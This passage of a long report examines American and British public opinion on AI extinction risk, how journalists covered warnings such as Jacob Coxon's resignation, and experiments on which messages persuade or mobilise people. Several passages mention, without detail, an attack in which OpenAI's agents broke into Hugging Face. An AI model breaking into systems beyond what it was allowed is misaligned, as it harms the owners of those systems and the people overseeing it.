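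Concern fell and then recovered on YouGov's older question about the end of the human race. In 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned. The figure was 36% around the start of December 2024, in a sample of 1,110 reported by MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025, 43% that June and 45% in April 2026. This nine-point recovery is larger than sampling error would usually produce, and all of it came before Coxon resigned. The 2023 poll came within weeks of the pause letter, so publicity may have raised concern temporarily. If so, a poll taken in mid-September 2026 would be a poor guide to opinion the following spring.

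The Reuters/Ipsos question may also be too coarse to detect what happened. It asks whether AI *could* endanger humankind, so someone whose estimate of the chance rose from 1% to 20% would give the same answer both times. September could have made people who already believed in the risk more frightened without persuading many others. The 2023 Rethink Priorities poll asked how likely extinction was within ten years, and asking that again could detect such a change.

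### How much it matters to people

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of all voters held this belief without putting AI in their top two. That leaves about 2% who did both, or roughly one in fourteen believers. Among the other voters, about one in eighteen put AI in their top two. These fractions are rough because of rounding, but believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter treated it as a leading issue.

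The phrase "don't care" in Jain's title is too strong, because a voter who can choose only two issues may care about many others. But people are also less worried about extinction than about other harms from AI. In YouGov's April poll, 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, while at least 37% were very concerned about each of fifteen other possible harms, with deepfakes highest at 63%. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, fewer people saw a high risk of extinction than of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), weakening people's ability to make their own decisions (62%) or increasing economic inequality (54%). When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

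Jain's explanation is that a danger stays theoretical until voters see it in their own lives, after which opinion can move fast. He compares it to abortion, where polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until the Supreme Court did it. As support, he notes that voters oppose banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. This explanation doesn't fit extinction well, because nobody could live through it and then change their vote. Only a smaller disaster could shift opinion this way, and Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make people care.

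The September warnings got people's attention. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, though following a story is a much weaker form of engagement than voting on it.

### What people want done

Support for regulating AI was high well before September and doesn't depend on fear of extinction. In April, 75% of YouGov's respondents wanted AI more regulated, although only 45% were concerned about the end of the human race. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. Since 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 13% of all adults must have supported the standards without that concern, or about half of those who weren't concerned.

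Support for a pause depends much more on which alternatives a poll offers. Politico's poll found 48% for pausing development, 31% for continuing and 22% undecided. Each option came with a reason. According to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, the reason for pausing was that AI is already good enough and a pause would reduce the risks, and the reason for continuing was that advanced AI could bring important benefits. Someone who is simply satisfied with today's chatbots could have picked the pause. The poll also had no option to slow down.

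Quinnipiac offered slowing development as one of four answers, and 47% chose it, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, likewise found that Americans want to slow development, and very few wanted to end it completely. Some of Politico's 48% would therefore probably have settled for slowing down. Reuters and Ipsos asked only about a slowdown, which 55% called a good thing and 13% a bad one. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found in October that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

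These majorities are easier to get when a question mentions no downside. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important for the United States to develop AI "safely and responsibly" than to stay ahead of other countries, which 23% preferred. Few people would say they oppose responsible development. Quinnipiac's question on standards is more informative because it mentions the delay, but a delay to AI would not noticeably harm most respondents. A question in which slower development meant forgoing cheaper medicine, or allowing a Chinese lead that respondents had reason to fear, would be a harder test of how much people would give up for safety.

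## How journalists select and present dissenting claims

Probably few of the people who followed the calls for an AI slowdown in September 2026 read Dario Amodei's 3,800-word essay calling for one. Most relied on journalists, who had judged the essay newsworthy and decided whom to ask about it and what to put in the headline.

### From claim to story

Reporters tend to pick alarming claims, partly because readers do. Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Freethink in *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the negative scenario gets more clicks, and that "there's no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". Sceptical claims benefit less from these incentives, since "this will probably not kill you" neither alarms readers nor accuses anyone. It is easier to get a sceptical claim covered when it includes an accusation. For example, in the BBC's May 2026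 article "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them", the linguist Emily Bender described the companies' alarms as part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

News also has to be new. Jacob Coxon's warning was at least a decade old, but his resignation was an event, with a date and a person in it. An employee who holds the same view and keeps his job gives a reporter little to hang a story on. Coxon also spoke in phrases that television could use. He asked one interviewer to imagine a million drones suddenly switching on around the world, according to a Fox News media column that appears in Spanish as Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares*. Evan Hubinger supplied a number, and CBS News fitted his employer, his figure and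 the death of all humans into one headline. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, complains that journalists "parrot the round numbers" and seldom ask for evidence. A probability suits news writing because a reporter can quote it correctly without being able to judge it. (Even the quoting can slip: Jones turns Hubinger's "more than 10%" into 10%.)

Some claims reach journalists with the help of communications firms. Pirate Wires, which covers Silicon Valley, reported that a firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had worked with Coxon on media appearances. Pirate Wires had seen an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* contrasts this report with Coxon's denial on Fox News. He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation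 to promote the announcement before posting it, which is compatible with the email. The firm's clients have included both Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher and prominent critic of AI hype, so people on more than one side of the debate have used it.

A reporter covering a claim needs someone to comment on it. The Fox columnist asks how journalists who cover everything from politics to war are supposed to judge the threat when the technology industry itself can't agree. They can check whether the speaker worked where he says he did and whether his colleagues share his view, as several of Coxon's did. Finding out whether the colleagues are right takes different sources and much more time. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, faults outlets for presenting Coxon as a brave whistleblower although he gave "zero evidence" that software was about to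 kill everyone. Bode has a point, because developers' fears are at best weak evidence of the danger itself. But he also says Coxon believes software has "gone sentient", when the warning concerned what future systems could do, and he wishes journalists had asked Coxon how he voted, which would have told readers nothing about AI.

The choice of commentators can also skew a story. A Czech article, Volny's *Experti popsali, jak by AI mohla vyhubit lidstvo* ("Experts described how AI could wipe out humanity"), quotes two British academics and Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI. One of the academics, Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence, argued nearly the opposite of the headline. He thought a truly clever AI would realise that it depends on people for materials, energy and data, and so would probably benefit humanity in the long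 term.

Headline writers also favor conflict. After critics accused Coxon of being a plant, the Washington Post ran an article headed "AI researcher who warned of 'disaster' is now a target of the right". Althouse (2026) quotes the headline in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* and regrets that the issue is becoming a left/right face-off, as climate change did. The article reported that the accusers had little evidence, but people who read only the headline would learn that the warning had become a partisan issue and not what disaster Coxon had warned of.

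Other outlets then retell the story, often without doing any reporting of their own. *Cựu chuyên gia Anthropic cảnh báo rủi ro AI trước năm 2030*, from the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức, drew on the Guardian but gave Coxon about five years at OpenAI and Anthropic instead of three. It also added the useful caution that no scientific evidence shows AI will cause extinction before 2030. The Argentine sports site that reposted the Fox column refers to the "cowardly" dangers of AI, presumably a mistranslation. These errors probably matter less than the number of copies. The Fox columnist thought the volume of coverage fed a sense of imminent crisis, even though he did not think most of the media had joined the pessimists. The summary above Linehan's (2026) Irish Times article, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, describes the coverage as leaving readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

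### False balance in climate coverage

A reporter who can't judge a claim can still quote somebody on each side. This becomes *false balance* when coverage gives both sides equal standing despite unequal evidence or expert opinion behind them. In the founding study, *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) searched four American newspapers (the Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Times and the Washington Post) for news stories from 1988 to 2002 that contained the phrase "global warming". They found 3,543 and sampled 636, then coded how each story treated the human contribution to warming and proposals for action. In a trial in which they coded separately, they agreed 93% of the time. They used the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as their benchmark.

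Of the 340 stories that discussed the human contribution to global warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it. Another 35% mentioned both views but stressed the human contribution, the approach judged closest to the science. A further 6% presented only the human contribution, and just 6% stressed doubt about it. Newspapers therefore rarely took the sceptics' side, but they misled readers by treating an uneven dispute as an even one. Of the 367 stories on action against warming, 78% gave similar weight to cautious, voluntary measures and urgent, mandatory ones.

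In 1988 and 1989 most stories stressed the human contribution, but in 1990 balanced accounts became the most common kind. By then a small group of sceptical scientists and spokespeople had organised, and newspapers were citing government officials more than scientists. The sceptics therefore gained standing in the press while the panel was becoming more confident that they were wrong. Boykoff and Boykoff explain this with an idea from earlier research, that balance is "a surrogate for validity checks", since a reporter without the time or expertise to test a claim can usually find someone who disputes it.

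Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that newspapers had a false balance problem but objects that the Boykoff study conflates what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection weakens the study's 78% figure, which concerns what to do about warming, much more than its 53% figure, which concerns whether humans contribute to it. Climate scientists can establish that emissions warm the planet, but whether governments should compel cuts or encourage them also depends on costs and values, so reporters have good reason to quote several sides on that question.

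A later study, *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019), compared the media visibility of 386 prominent climate contrarians with that of 386 of the most cited climate scientists across about 100,000 English-language articles. It drew the contrarians from speakers at a series of sceptical conferences, lead authors on a report that rivalled the UN climate panel's, and people profiled by DeSmog, a project that tracks climate disinformation.

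| Comparison | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outlets, 386 people in each group | 26,072 | 17,530 | contrarians, 49% |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 386 people in each group | 2,482 | 2,463 | contrarians, 1% |
| 30 mainstream outlets, 224 published researchers in each group | 1,619 | 2,235 | scientists, 38% |

Most of the contrarians' lead came from blogs and smaller sites. Mainstream outlets mentioned them about as often as the scientists, but only because the list of contrarians includes politicians and business people who had published no climate research. Petersen and colleagues suggest that the similar numbers in mainstream outlets may reflect journalists seeking balance. That may be right, but a count of names can't establish it, because an article that mentions a senator to refute him adds as much to the total as one that agrees with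 him. The selection method also favored the contrarians, who made the list partly by being public figures, while the scientists made it by being cited in journals.

### Whether the idea transfers to AI

Both climate studies measured the press against an expert consensus, but expert opinion on AI is much more spread out. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A broadcaster who wanted airtime to match expert opinion would have to decide how high an estimate counts as a warning, and no cutoff is obviously correct. With a cutoff of 10%, people giving warnings would get 38 minutes in every 100. With a cutoff of 5%, the median answer in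 the survey that Kauk summarised, they would get about half the airtime. With a cutoff of 50%, they would get much less.

The usual format of two opposing guests also suits AI risk badly. The climate dispute was over whether people were contributing to the warming, so two guests could at least represent the two answers. AI experts give probabilities from zero to near certainty, and many fall somewhere in between. A debate between Nate Soares and Jensen Huang would show viewers the two ends of the range and leave out the researcher who thinks the chance is 5% and finds that worrying. Telling the audience where a speaker stands within the range would be more accurate, though less entertaining.

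False balance is still possible on narrower questions. It is a matter of record that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a reporter who gave equal time to someone denying it would repeat the mistake made in climate coverage. A reporter could err in the other direction by implying that experts are evenly split on whether today's models are about to kill everyone, since even Hubinger thinks the risk from present models is low. Deciding whether to pause development is like deciding what to do about climate change. Experts can say what a pause might achieve, but their views don't settle whether its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

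### What content analyses have counted

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest count of how often journalists mention extinction. It covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, dated January 2022 to October 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 16,312 of them as reporting harms. About 7% of the articles reporting harms, or about 3% of all the articles, mentioned existential risks. Of the articles reporting harms, 51% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 33% mentioned legal and rights issues such as privacy and discrimination. An article could fall into several categories. The existential risk category also includes loss of control and war, so stories about literal extinction were probably rarer still.

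These figures are approximate. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge readers are probably under-represented. GPT-4o's labels scored 0.60 when compared with those of human coders, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The researchers then kept only the six categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases the humans found.

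The choice of categories matters at least as much as the accuracy of the coding. A second paper, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), used different categories for 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. It placed 20% of the American articles under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Someone could quote that as the share of coverage devoted to dangerous AI, nearly three times the 7%, but the category combines two opposite complaints. Left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about unreliable AI, such as chatbots whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI powerful enough to annihilate humankind. Right-leaning outlets also mentioned existential risks more often in the 27-country sample, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8% for left-leaning ones. This pattern may have changed since Donald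 Trump called the danger a hoax, two years after these samples end.

Journalists wrote less often about AI causing human extinction before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzes 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned massive job losses. The most common criticism, in 53% of the articles, was that AI has technical shortcomings.

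Newer studies mostly measure tone. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers 8,924 articles about AI and 4,000 about other subjects, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. The researchers had two language models state the moral of each story. North American articles about AI were 15 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap fell to 5 points once the researchers adjusted for the more negative tone of North American news. The models rated 33% of North American AI stories as negative, compared with 41% of the other North American stories. The comparison with China deserves some caution because Chinese outlets that publish in English may write mainly for foreigners.

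Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) covers more recent articles, which people coded by hand. Of 498 Danish articles on AI in companies, 47% were positive and 32% neutral. A sample of business stories would contain hardly any about extinction. None of these samples reaches 2026, so they describe the press before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) calls the study of AI discourse at scale "relatively small", partly because the subject is new.

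### Whom the press treats as an expert

Philip Ball thinks journalists defer to the wrong people. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in Prospect, Ball (2026) contends that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. He recalls that when Geoffrey Hinton backed Hubinger's estimate on *Newsnight*, the presenter could only answer, "Wow. Oh my god." He also quotes Bender, who laments "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". In Ball's account, journalists readily believe insiders, whether they promote AI or fear it, but ignore the critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

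The content analyses support part of the complaint. Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that nearly 60% of articles in six British outlets, over eight months, focused on industry products, announcements and initiatives. The factsheet for that 2018 study, *An Industry-Led Debate*, found that more sources came from industry than from any other group. Vicsek and colleagues found something similar a few years later. Of their 208 articles, 155 cited someone from a company and eight cited an activist. Coverage was mainly favourable in 71% of the articles where every source had a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12% of those where none did.

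Those insiders were mostly promoting products, though, so the counts don't show that journalists believed insiders who gave warnings. There is some evidence that such insiders got little space. In *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), the media-analysis company Carma analyzed 12,000 articles from 2025 and found that Sam Altman received 33% of the coverage of AI leaders and Amodei 4%, although Amodei's company had made safety its selling point.

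Journalists also have a practical reason to rely on insiders, who have seen models and test results that outsiders have not. At a March 2026 event covered in *The AI stories we tell* (2026), Niamh McIntyre of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described structural barriers that make it hard to hold private AI companies accountable. Insiders' access justifies asking Coxon what goes on inside the companies, but it's a weaker reason to ask him whether humanity will survive.

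Former employees don't fit Ball's picture very well. They appeared in 32 of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues examined, and 56% of those articles were mainly critical of AI, compared with 30% of the articles that cited people still in business. Newspapers were therefore already using former employees as critics four years before Coxon resigned. The researchers give the example of Gebru, whom Google fired and whose view of AI hype is close to Bender's.

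The claim that journalists ignore critics is harder to support. Experts without a company affiliation appeared in 134 of the 208 articles, although some of them were developing AI at universities and so had a stake in it too. The critics' main point, that AI does less than its makers promise, was the most common criticism in the sample. Large outlets have also given Bender plenty of space. The list of press appearances at The AI Con, the website for her book with Alex Hanna, includes a lunch interview in the Financial Times, though the headline labelled her "AI sceptic Emily Bender". Journalists label Yudkowsky too, usually as a "doomer".

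People who warn about AI risk have long complained that journalists treat their concerns as science fiction. The articles from 2021 and 2022 are consistent with this complaint, since the few writers who used the word "superintelligence" tended to criticise it as unrealistic. As late as January 2026, National Geographic published an article in which Bender argued that AI ending humanity is a story the media created, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Horvathova's thesis at the London School of Economics examines how British news mixes science-fiction narratives with talk of existential risk. She closely reads selected articles, so her study can't establish how common the mixture was.

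Journalists seem to have neglected claims about AI risk more often than they ridiculed them. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) reports that only a small share of Wall Street Journal articles before 2016 covered AI risks of any kind. But *Method, Mind, and Morality* describes a study of 30 years of the New York Times that found growing concern about losing control of AI. The idea appeared in a leading newspaper well before most readers took an interest.

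People who complain about coverage can also be wrong about what it contains. AI experts told researchers in 2022 that the public needed more stories about the limited AI that exists and fewer fantasies about superintelligence. Vicsek and colleagues found that AI coverage in three of the most influential American newspapers was already almost entirely about limited AI. The experts may have had films or other outlets in mind, or remembered the stories that annoyed them.

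## How wording and counterarguments change minds

Experiments can test whether articles about AI change minds by randomly assigning people to read different texts. The groups should be alike on average beforehand, so the text is the most likely cause of any difference in their answers afterwards. Counting what newspapers print can't show whether the articles change minds, because people who read frightening articles about AI may have been frightened already.

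### How an emphasis frame works

Most people hold mixed views of AI, such as that it may help doctors find cancer but may also take jobs. When a pollster asks whether they support developing it, few people weigh everything they know. They rely mostly on whatever comes to mind, which can depend on a message they have just read. An *emphasis frame* works by bringing one consideration to mind, which in theory requires no new facts. But an article about the risks of AI usually tells readers something they didn't know, so experiments with whole articles measure the effects of emphasis and information together.

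Very short messages seem to have little effect on opinion. In a 2021 experiment, 58% of people who saw no message supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a sentence saying that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and 55% of those who read that it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity".

An experiment published in *Science Communication* in 2025 used longer texts and found larger effects. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 American adults, who all read a one-sentence definition of AI. A control group then answered the questions, while the other participants first read a mock news article of a little over 400 words that stressed either the benefits of AI or its risks. Both articles covered the same topics, such as health care, jobs and education. On education, the benefits article promised teaching tailored to each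 child, and the risks article warned that students might never learn to write.

| Answer, on a seven-point scale | Change after the benefits article | Change after the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive impact on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Benefits of AI outweigh its risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
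| Importance of federal regulation | no significant change | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI | no significant change | +0.31 |

A drop of 0.80 would result if four out of five readers moved down by one point. The reported figures for the second and third questions are identical, which may be a copying error. The risks article had two to three times the effect of the benefits article wherever both had an effect, and it also lowered readers' trust in science to solve problems. Perhaps bad news about AI affects readers more than good news does, or perhaps the risks article was better written.

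The true effects are probably somewhat smaller. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so the people left in the article groups may have been more attentive than the controls. Participants also answered right after reading, when a frame's effect should be strongest. The risks article covered errors, surveillance and unfeeling robots, so its readers were responding to complaints about AI in daily life, and people may respond differently to a warning of extinction.

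Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but their views on whether AI would replace human workers barely changed. The result on losing control of AI, the question closest to the articles' subject, was inconclusive. This may be because the researchers asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a real change harder to detect.

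The same experiment tested wording. Critics of AI hype argue that language treating software as a person inflates people's expectations and fears. Another 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI in one of two versions. In one, they read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other, that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind the models. The evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could still build up over years of reading. But in a single sitting, a text's subject seems to matter much more than its verbs.

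### Which messages people say they would act on

Persuading people means changing what they believe, while mobilising them means getting them to act on beliefs they may already hold, for example by signing a petition. Campaigners on AI risk increasingly see mobilising people as their real problem. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a group that encourages people to work on reducing the danger, says most people are already worried but the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them." This is consistent with the polls. About 300 people marched past AI companies' offices in London in early 2026, in the biggest AI protest Britain had seen, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*.

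Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would mobilise more people. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. They and their colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages and asked which would be most and which least likely to make the person act, for instance by contacting a local representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they could call every message compelling.

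Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children scored more alike than those on any other theme, which suggests that wording mattered less for children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-to-last in most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

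The test measures only how the messages compare with one another. A message can rank below 17 others and still persuade people who see it alone. Three messages are also a small sample of the ways to talk about a theme. Mental health ranked low largely because of one odd message, in which a speaker says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been neutral. One or two badly written messages could have lowered the ranking of existential risk in the same way. People were also predicting their own behaviour, which they may do poorly.

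A British trial gives the ranking some support. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people. In Truthout's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally*, the group reports that environmental damage made people most willing to act and that extinction came last. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives scores from the trial with environmental damage set at 100: jobs got 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that figure combines all the arguments, so it doesn't show that any one of them produced signatures.

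Jobs came top in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. Trippenbach and colleagues included no environmental messages in the American test, so jobs might have come second there too if they had. Their focus groups also suggest that jobs could disappoint as a campaign theme, because people cared a great deal about their jobs but thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely connected the worry to politics. In the British trial, anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People usually need somebody to be angry at, and Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, which tested five policy messages, found that the strongest ones named who was responsible and what choice they were making. It is easier to blame a company that wants to build a data centre beside a village than a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

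The LessWrong post also notes that a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures, six times the attendance at the London march. This comparison makes the difference look larger than it is, because signing a petition takes far less time than marching through London.

### The Engagious dial tests

In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see how they react to each sentence. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script that worked began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to emerging dangers, catastrophic ones, and finally proposed regulations.

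In the first round, participants supported the regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, but the script didn't convince all of them that catastrophe was plausible. It relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but conservatives hardly at all. Before the second round, details of the Hugging Face attack came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that participants stopped treating warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

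This result suggests that people can take extinction seriously if a message first shows them something that has already happened. The evidence is only suggestive because the firm also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for example by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. It also used separate rounds of focus groups instead of randomly assigning people to a script, and it doesn't report how many people took part or how far the dials moved.

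Both organisations have an interest in their results. Trippenbach and colleagues say they want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI, and they think concern about everyday harms can lead to rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. Engagious names no client, but it presents its main finding as "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". It also calls the arguments in the optimistic script it tested weak, and someone trying to sell AI might have written a better script. These interests are more likely to have exaggerated how well the winning messages work than to have pushed extinction down the ranking, because people who worry about extinction would presumably have been glad to find that talking about it works.

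Some of them already act on the finding. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute launched an $8 million advertising campaign. Combs (2026) describes two of its advertisements in *'Protect what's human'*. One asks whether the next generation will grow up with human friends, teachers and first dates, and the other praises the hands that built America. Neither description mentions extinction.

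The strategy's drawback is that a voter who signs a petition about chatbots and children has not come to believe that AI could kill everyone, and might be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns on everyday harms could stall at such symbolic measures. They hope the campaigns will instead lead to audits and safety tests, which would also help against larger dangers, but they say this depends on what campaigners and politicians do next.

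### Why extinction might be a weak message

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people don't respond to warnings of extinction. They admit that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence on AI.

Avoidance of thoughts about death does not seem to be the main reason messages about existential risk do poorly. According to terror management theory, a reminder of mortality makes people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview, and push the reminder away. If this were the main obstacle, other messages about death should fail too. But messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and messages about children did very well even though the focus groups kept bringing up teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Internet searches for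 AI suicide also rose sharply after one such case in August 2025, which suggests that people are willing to think about some deaths.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and more than five-hundredfold in three, which few people would guess. Many warnings depend on this kind of growth because they predict that AI will speed up the research that improves it. The bias may well explain why a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unreal to many readers. It explains less about the ranking of messages, since the idea of extinction could frighten someone who has no view about how fast AI improves.

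The third reason is distance from daily life. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. This reason fits the evidence best, because it predicts that arguments about jobs, children and local data centres will persuade people more than arguments about extinction. It can also explain an awkward counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinion about nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities.

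A danger can seem distant, however, either because it has never materialised or because it would not affect the listener personally. The Hugging Face attack harmed none of the people in the Engagious groups, but it seems to have made them take the danger seriously. Showing that a danger is real may therefore persuade people more than showing that it is close to home, though closeness may matter more for getting them to act. Climate researchers have studied distance for longer, and their results conflict. People who see climate change as near generally do more about it, but some studies find no effect or the reverse. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) compared 17 ways of motivating 7,624 people and found that those stressing social relevance did best at getting people to share news articles.

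The LessWrong post gives another explanation, which it credits to Trippenbach and colleagues, although it isn't among their three. It argues that a motivating story needs somebody to rescue, and if everyone dies there is no survivor to root for and nothing for the listener to do. A climate policy experiment with about 6,000 people, reported in *The narrative of policy change* (Page, Ruebeck and Walsh, 2023), makes this plausible. Telling some of them about a new American climate law strengthened their belief that government responds to citizens, but only by 0.07 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread of answers). Watching a short fictional film about the campaigners behind such a law strengthened it by 0.5 and raised donations to lobbying organisations by 19%. If the same holds for AI, a warning that includes people who succeed in preventing the disaster could work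 much better than the AI warnings in these tests.

### What happens when people read an argument

In the tests above, people mostly reacted to a theme, whereas an argument gives them reasons they can accept or reject. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal experiment on about 570 Americans in four rounds, the largest of which had 500 participants. Each person first estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of 11 texts, rated how compelling it was, and estimated the chance again. Ten of the texts argued that AI is dangerous. The researchers introduced the other, a placebo, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

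In the largest round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, a surplus of upward moves this large would still occur by chance roughly one time in thirty. People's reasons for changing their estimates are also hard to interpret. One participant rated an argument four out of five for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero. The argument about music was the third most compelling of the 11 but the third worst at raising estimates.

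The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to hit the same spot twice. Those who clicked a button for a range of probabilities gave lower initial estimates. Nathan Young, who ran the survey with a colleague, suggests that buttons for "under 1%" and "1 to 5%" made low answers look socially acceptable. If so, the p(doom) a pollster records depends partly on the form.

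The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes going out of control, such as people using catastrophic tools or events moving too fast. Arguments about hostile or superior machines did less well, and an appeal to expert opinion did worst. The argument about speed did well, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people can't take rapid growth seriously. But with about 45 people reading each text, a different sample could easily have produced a different order.

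Asking people directly whether a text changed their minds suggests much larger effects. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, 79% of participants said they were more concerned after spending an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. People may say this after reading a warning because the questioner plainly hopes they will, or because they were already concerned and the warning reminded them why. Comparing answers from before and after reading avoids the second problem but not the first.

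Reading a full essay may change minds more than reading a paragraph. The blogger Scott Alexander assigned some 3,000 of his readers to one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk, and the fifth, on whether we live in a simulation, served as a placebo. He reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016) that concern about AI risk rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and that readers of the AI essays ended up significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later among readers who responded again.

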